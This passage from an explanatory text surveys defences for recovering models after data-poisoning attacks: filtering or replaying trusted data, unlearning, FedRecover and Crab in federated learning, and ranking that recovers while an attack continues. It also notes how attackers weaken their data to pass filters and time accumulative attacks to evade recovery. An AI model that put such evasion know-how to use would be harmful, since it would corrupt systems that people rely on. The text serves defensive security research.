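The replay must not repeat the attack. An operator who knows which contributor was hostile and has a record of who supplied each example can leave out everything from that contributor. Otherwise, the operator can filter the stored data or replay only data from trusted people. A filter as accurate as the one by Müller and colleagues would reduce a hostile share of 10% to 2.4%, and the long-run shift in the running mean from 1.0 to 0.24.

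Excluding only some of the attackers can still reduce the damage. In the water experiments, the physical rules excluded a different number of the three hostile plants in each run. Excluding all three removed all the damage, and excluding one removed between 75% and 86% of it. When the rules excluded none, they still removed between 19% and 40%, because the attackers had weakened their data to pass them.

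Machine unlearning can delete records without a rollback, but only those that the operator has identified. An attacker may also have designed those records to make deletion slow.

In federated learning, the server can't replay the data because it never had them. It can start again with only the honest clients, but each of them has to repeat its share of the training. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reduces this work by storing the updates from every round and estimating what each honest client would have sent if the attackers had never taken part. The estimate starts from the client's old update and corrects it for the difference between the old model and the rebuilt one. Suppose a client whose data are all 0 sent an update of −0.05 to a running mean that the attacker had pushed up to 1. If the rebuilt mean is 0, the correction adds 0.05 and the estimated update is 0, which is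 correct. For neural networks, the estimates contain errors that can build up, so the server asks clients for exact updates at the start, at regular intervals, when an estimate looks abnormal, and at the end. Cao and colleagues report that the method was accurate and required little work from clients on four datasets, for both backdoors and attacks on overall accuracy.

FedRecover goes back to the initial model and needs the full history, but Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* that neither is necessary. They note that detectors need many updates to identify a hostile client, so the model is usually poisoned by then, but early versions have often changed very little. Their method, Crab, estimates how strongly the hostile clients influenced each stored model and restores the latest one with influence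 below a threshold. It keeps data only from the rounds in which the model changed most, and only for the clients that mattered most in those rounds. In tests on three datasets, Crab recovered faster and used less memory than earlier methods, with a slight loss of performance. Jiang and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, a limit on how far the recovered model can be from one retrained from scratch.

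Crab suits a finite training run better than a continuous stream. It divides the training history into periods in which the loss falls by a fixed percentage, but when the data drift, the loss may rise and fall indefinitely. An attacker may also join at any time, and the preparatory rounds of an accumulative attack might change the model too little for Crab to store them.

*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) describes a more recent scheme that also rebuilds the model from stored snapshots and estimated updates. It checks each estimate against a threshold before using it. A low threshold flags too many estimates and increases computation, while a high one may let harmful updates back into the recovered model.

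These methods assume that the operator has already identified and excluded the hostile clients. RankGuard's results suggest that a learner can sometimes recover while the attack continues. In the test with the fully informed attacker, the version that used random parts of the click history gave hostile models more weight than honest ones at first. After about 12,000 searches, or 120 per user, the honest models had more weight, and ranking quality rose to nearly the level of a system that knew which users were hostile.
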